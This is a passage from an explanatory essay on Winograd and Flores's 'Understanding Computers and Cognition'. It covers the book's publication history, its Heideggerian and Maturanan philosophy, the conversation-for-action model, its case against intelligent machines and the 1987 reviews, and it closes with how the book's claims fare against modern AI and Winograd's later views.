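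The design chapters probably focus so much on managers and offices because of Flores's practical work. That work is a weaker explanation for why the book has design chapters at all, since both men had their own reasons for wanting to make something useful out of the philosophy. This is an inference from dates and titles, as neither man says in the preface or in his interviews that the company changed the book's direction.

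### Publication

The intended readers had changed along with the subject. The 1978 draft was among the papers for a university seminar, but Winograd and Flores addressed the finished book to "everyone (expert and layperson alike)" with a serious interest in computers. They wrote that they had not tried to make it scholarly. Much of what they cite comes from popular books and the press, because they thought what the public believes about computers matters more in the end than academic debate.

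Ablex first published the book as an academic hardback in 1986, at $24.95. O'Malley's review lists its length as 207 pages and Winograd's CV as 220. The preface and other front matter would account for the difference.

Neither author has explained in the preface or in his interviews why they went to Ablex. Winograd had a connection with the firm, which in 1981 had co-published *Perspectives on Cognitive Science*, a collection edited by Don Norman that reprinted Winograd's 1980 article. But he also had one with Addison-Wesley, which had published his syntax textbook and could have reached more of the general readers he and Flores wanted. Perhaps Addison-Wesley turned the book down, or Winograd and Flores never offered it.

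The book became fashionable, as McCarthy had predicted. Addison-Wesley issued the paperback in 1987, and the American Society for Information Science named it the best information science book of that year. Five translations followed, and in 2017 Fisher wrote that the book had never been out of print.

Many citations confuse the two editions by giving "Addison-Wesley, 1986", which combines the paperback's publisher with the hardback's year. Fisher made this mistake in 2009, though he correctly named Ablex in 2017. The same mistake appears in the list of Winograd's works at the end of Vendelø's interview, even though Winograd had reviewed the transcript. The most likely explanation is that most people owned the paperback and took the publisher's name from the cover and the year from the original copyright notice inside.

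## How is the book organised, and what is the "new foundation for design"?

The book has twelve chapters in three parts. Winograd and Flores spend the first six on philosophy, including Heidegger's, the next four on computers, intelligence and language, and only the last two on design. In the preface, they admit that readers interested mainly in design may doubt that philosophy has any practical use for them. They answer that theories about life, language and action have "a profound influence on the shape of what we build".

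### The rationalistic tradition and the case against it

After the introduction, chapter 2 describes the rationalistic tradition, the view Winograd and Flores want to replace. B. Scot Rousse's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) sums up the tradition as three assumptions: that intelligence consists of formal operations on explicit representations, that acting means solving separate problems by choosing among definite alternatives, and that communicating means transmitting information. Rousse is a philosopher who has worked with Flores for years, so he is hardly neutral, but SHRDLU closely fits his description of the tradition.

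In chapter 3 Winograd and Flores begin their own account with two German philosophers, Hans-Georg Gadamer and his teacher Martin Heidegger. Hermeneutics started as the theory of how to interpret difficult texts, such as scripture and law. Gadamer argued that readers always bring assumptions from their own time and language. A judge reading a two-hundred-year-old statute can't put all of hers aside, because without them the words would mean nothing to her. She can notice one assumption and correct it, but only while relying on others. Winograd and Flores extend this to all understanding. What a person takes for granted forms a background that nobody can spell out in full.

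Winograd and Flores take from Heidegger the point that a carpenter driving in a nail doesn't consult a mental description of the hammer. As Claire O'Malley explains in *Book Reviews*, the ability comes from familiarity with hammering. While the work goes well, the hammer is "ready-to-hand" and the carpenter hardly notices it. If the head comes loose, she notices the hammer as an object with a weight, a handle and a fault. Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown. They think people form representations at these moments, so a theory that starts from representations gets the order wrong.

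Capurro (1992), in *Informatics and Hermeneutics*, objected that Winograd and Flores had simplified Heidegger and missed his point. Heidegger distinguished between a tool that is damaged, one that is missing and one that is in the way, and in none of these cases does the tool become a mere object. On this reading, the carpenter still sees a hammer, and she notices what it was for, which was to drive a nail into a shelf that someone is waiting for. Capurro's version may be more useful to designers, because when a printer fails, its owner usually thinks about the letter she has to send, not about the properties of printers.

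Chapter 4 sets out the biology behind Maturana's rejection of inner pictures. Events outside the nervous system trigger changes in it, but the activity of the whole system determines what those changes are. Over time an organism and its surroundings come to fit each other, which Maturana called structural coupling. This is roughly what happens with a saddle and its rider, as the leather wears to the rider's shape and the rider's posture adjusts to the leather. The fit is just the result of long contact, though an observer could say that the saddle contains information about the rider. Maturana thought of memory similarly, as the ability to act suitably when a situation recurs, which doesn't require a stored picture.

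Capurro thought Maturana's and Heidegger's ideas fit together badly. In Maturana's biology, a living thing is a closed system that maintains its own boundary, whereas Heidegger held that people are always already "outside", among things and other people. Winograd and Flores use both men to argue against the idea that the mind works with inner pictures of the world, and the contradiction does little harm to that argument. It would matter more to a reader who wanted a single theory of the mind from the book.

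### Water in the refrigerator

Chapter 5, on language, includes a conversation about a refrigerator. One person asks whether there is any water in it, and the other says yes. The first person looks inside and can't find any. The other explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

If the first person was thirsty, the answer was useless and perhaps a lie. If they wanted to store a chemical that reacts with moisture, they needed to know about the eggplant. The words and the contents of the refrigerator are the same in both cases, and only the purpose of the question differs. Redefining "water" as a drinkable amount in a container would suit the thirsty person but give the chemist the wrong answer.

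Winograd and Flores doubt that people can settle what is literally true before they consider anyone's purpose. If you asked whether condensation on the back wall or an ice pack counts as water in the refrigerator, most people would want to know why you were asking. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, which uses the same exchange, answers "It depends" to the question of whether the statement was true, and adds that it is the wrong question. A defender of literal meaning can say that the answer was true but unhelpful, since anybody could guess that the questioner wanted a drink. The philosopher Paul Grice published a theory along these lines in 1975. It explains the questioner's annoyance well, but it assumes that people can settle the literal truth first.

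O'Malley agreed that language needs a shared background but insisted that at some point it "has to refer to the world". She was right. If the refrigerator had held no water at all, the answer would have been wrong for both the chemist and the thirsty person. The example shows only that purposes determine which facts matter, not that there are no facts apart from purposes.

Winograd and Flores think language can work without an objective standard of meaning, though they don't conclude that words can mean anything. It works as long as speaker and listener understand each other well enough for breakdowns to be rare, and are willing to talk things through when one happens.

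### A request from start to finish

Searle had sorted speech acts by their point. A speaker can assert that something is so, try to get the hearer to do something, commit to doing something, bring something about by declaring it (as when a registrar marries a couple), or express a feeling. Winograd and Flores were most interested in requests and promises, which both concern a future action, and in how one leads to the other. They called the whole sequence a conversation for action. Winograd's *A language/action perspective on the design of cooperative work* reprints the book's diagram of it and explains the steps.

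Suppose that Anna, a manager, wants the sales figures from her colleague Ben by Friday.

1. Anna makes the request. It has "conditions of satisfaction", meaning whatever would count as having done it: which figures, how complete, by when.
2. Ben can promise, refuse or make a counter-offer. If he refuses, the conversation is over. He offers Monday instead. Anna can accept this, reject it or propose something else, such as Friday without the export figures. She accepts Monday, so Ben now owes her the figures.
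3. Ben compiles them. This work doesn't appear in the diagram, which contains only acts of language.
4. Ben tells Anna that he has finished.
5. Anna looks at the figures. If she declares herself satisfied, the conversation is complete. If she finds a region missing, she says so, and Ben's promise is still open.

Along the way, Ben may go back on his promise, or Anna may withdraw her request. The conversation is then also complete, in the sense that neither is waiting for the other, even though no figures have been produced.

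Several of these acts can happen in silence. If Anna says nothing for a fortnight, Ben will reasonably assume she is satisfied. They may also disagree about what she asked for, because the conditions of satisfaction depend on how each of them understood the request. They then need a second conversation to clarify the request. Winograd gives the example of a nurse who hears that a patient should have some diazine and asks about the dose.

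At each point there are only a few possible next moves, so a computer can keep track of them. It can show that Ben owes Anna something by Monday without understanding sales or either person. Winograd and Flores used the theory of language to propose software that helps people keep track of what they have agreed to do, having given up on programs that understand what people say to each other.

### The case against intelligent machines

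In chapter 6 Winograd and Flores combine the philosophy, the biology and the theory of speech acts into what they call a new orientation, and in Part II they apply it to computers. Chapter 7 covers representation in programs, chapter 8 intelligence, chapter 9 understanding language, and chapter 10 the directions AI research was taking at the time. Part II made AI researchers angry. In it, Winograd and Flores conclude that nobody can build a machine that exhibits intelligent behaviour or even successfully models it.

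The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program works with the objects, properties and rules that its programmers have written into it.
2. To write these down, the programmers must decide in advance what will matter. They decide this from a background that they can state only in part, and stating more of it is a job without an end.
3. Intelligence shows itself above all in breakdowns, when the existing description of a situation no longer fits and someone has to see it in a new way. People do this by drawing on their background.
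4. The program has only the part of the background that somebody managed to write down. When a situation falls outside that part, it has nothing to draw on.
5. So the program's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers, and it lasts only as long as the situation stays within what they foresaw.

Dreyfus had already argued much of this, and Winograd and Flores added the idea of commitment. They held that understanding a request means being able to take it on and accept responsibility for it, and that a computer can't be responsible for anything.

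O'Malley noticed a weakness in the second step. She couldn't tell whether Winograd and Flores meant that writing down the whole background was logically impossible or only that it was hopeless in practice. If it is only hopeless in practice, machines like this are very hard to build, and the book's conclusion is too strong. If it is logically impossible, the conclusion still needs another premise, that a machine can get a background only if somebody writes it down. In 1986 most AI researchers would have accepted that premise without much thought, because they worked by writing things down.

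### The reviews of 1987

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed several reviews of the book together with a reply. One was Stefik and Bobrow's *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1987). Bobrow had been Winograd's partner on KRL, the kind of project the book turned against. William Clancey's *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986), first issued as a Stanford report, was friendlier and had the subtitle "a favorable interpretation". Clancey thought the book attacked illusions about computers rather than the technology, and Winograd and Flores quoted this with approval.

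Judging from Winograd and Flores's reply, a main objection was that nobody could say exactly what the rationalistic tradition was. The objection is reasonable, because a researcher who doesn't know what the tradition includes can't tell whether the book is about her program, and Winograd and Flores can always say that a successful program falls outside it. They conceded that the tradition has no precise definition, but answered that people take part in a tradition without choosing or designing it, and that it would be foolish to ignore its power just because nobody can define it.

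That is a good answer if the aim is to make engineers aware of their habits, but a poor one if the aim is to prove that something cannot be built, because such a proof has to specify which machines it covers. O'Malley made a related complaint a year later, writing that Winograd and Flores had caricatured AI work on language into a straw man.

Winograd and Flores also used their theory to explain why the reviewers had read the book so differently. They argued that words don't carry information from writer to reader, and that each reader's background shapes what he or she finds in them. This argument has some merit, but an author could make it about any hostile review. They also had to deny that a background is a set of beliefs, desires and dispositions, because a programmer could at least begin to enter a set of beliefs into a computer.

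### What the new foundation is

Part III starts with managers. Winograd and Flores think the hard part of a decision is seeing what the options are. The textbook account starts later, with a manager who lists the options, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. In chapter 11 they describe management as an extended conversation about what to do, and they want software to support this conversation instead of making decisions.

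In chapter 12 they advise designers to make tools that people can use without thinking about them, and to anticipate breakdowns. They warn against programs that imitate a human ability only up to a point, because these fail in ways that make no sense to the user. Someone typing English to a database in 1986 could not know which sentences it would accept, whereas a menu at least shows the options. O'Malley also quotes their view that the most successful designs fit the basic structure of the work they are for, without modelling everything about it, and leave people room to change them. The spreadsheet is a good example, though not one of theirs, because it contains no model of anyone's business and people have used it to run all kinds of businesses.

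The subtitle follows from this. The old foundation for design is the rationalistic tradition, which leads engineers to ask what information a person needs and how a machine could process it. The new foundation leads them to start with people already doing something together, mostly through language, and ask how a tool would change that. Winograd and Flores put the point most broadly in the preface: "in designing tools we are designing ways of being". Rousse illustrates it with the smartphone, which made phone calls convenient but also put people in constant contact and changed how they follow the news, find their way and look for company. Winograd makes a more modest claim about the workplace, that anyone who introduces a computer system is also redesigning the work.

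If designers shape how people live, they would seem to be responsible for the results. At the 2020 panel from Northwestern's Center for HCI + Design, Winograd mentioned a journalist's complaint that the founders of Facebook and Twitter should have thought about harmful speech before they built their platforms. He replied that there are "extreme limits" to anyone's ability to predict where a technology will lead, and that this changes the question of how to take responsibility. Capurro objected to the very idea of a new foundation. He thought that trying to master technology by replacing an old paradigm with a new one was itself typical of the thinking that Winograd and Flores wanted to leave behind.

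The promissory note that Winograd saw at the end of the book covers much unfinished work. For example, Winograd and Flores tell designers to anticipate breakdowns but provide no method for doing so. O'Malley described a case where a method would have helped. The Alternate Reality Kit, an experimental program of 1987, showed simulated objects that behaved much like real ones, but it also had a slider for changing the strength of gravity. The slider is useful, but it may also jolt people out of the illusion. Designers need to know how to soften the jolt, and the book only gives them words for describing it. The book also doesn't explain how to decide which ways of being are worth designing for.

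Winograd's next step was cautious. In the paper with the diagram, he applies the theory to nurses' work on a hospital ward but stops before designing a system for them. He writes that a perspective produces the questions designers have to answer but won't settle all of them.

### The claim about machines since 1986

Winograd and Flores's 1986 claim is false as a statement about what machines can do. They were writing about programs whose representations people had written by hand, but today's leading models learn from data and plainly behave intelligently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the leading models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people hours. Nobody could foresee every problem in a job that long and write a rule for it.

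The argument fails because the premise that O'Malley's question exposes is wrong. Models learn much of the background from text, as they do for the sentence about the Coke bottle. But the trouble with hand-written rules was real, and it helps explain why the field moved on from them.

Understanding is a separate matter, because Winograd and Flores tied it to commitment. If a coding agent says it will fix a fault by tonight and doesn't, the customer will complain to the company that runs it. On their account, the agent hasn't promised anything, however good its code is, and no performance test could show that it had. Critics can fairly reply that this has more to do with law and custom than with machines, since people decide who can be held to a promise and could decide differently.

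Winograd had dropped the strongest form of the claim long before these models appeared. In 2000 he told Vendelø that he saw no ultimate limits on machine intelligence, which fits his view of thinking as mechanical. He had also noticed the success of statistical methods in speech recognition. When he was a student, researchers argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, dictation programs were getting up to 90 percent of it right without any logical understanding. He expected more successes that would rely on processing power, without anyone believing that the machine was thinking like a person. He was less accurate in expecting deeper progress to come from biology, perhaps after decades of research on real brains, rather than from more work on computers.

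At the 2020 panel he said there were many things in the book that he "would still say today in the same way". He acknowledged that the field had moved from representations to machine learning, but was more worried about what people were using it for. Computers were making judgements in business and the justice system that he thought people should make.

By October 2025 Winograd had changed where he drew the line between people and computers. In *What's up with AI*, a talk at the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) listed ten things that might separate the two, including consciousness, intelligence, understanding and meaning, and then added care as an eleventh. He took his account of care from Rousse and a co-author, who describe it as the way people find themselves already involved with what matters to them, such as a child or a friendship, before they stop to think about their values. This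 claim differs from the book's because a machine could do any task a person can do and still not care whether it got done.

In the talk, Winograd says he thinks attempts to align AI with "human values" rest on the naive assumption that people can put what matters to them into words once and for all and have a machine optimise for it. He and Flores made much the same argument in 1986 against the idea that everything a person takes for granted can be written down.
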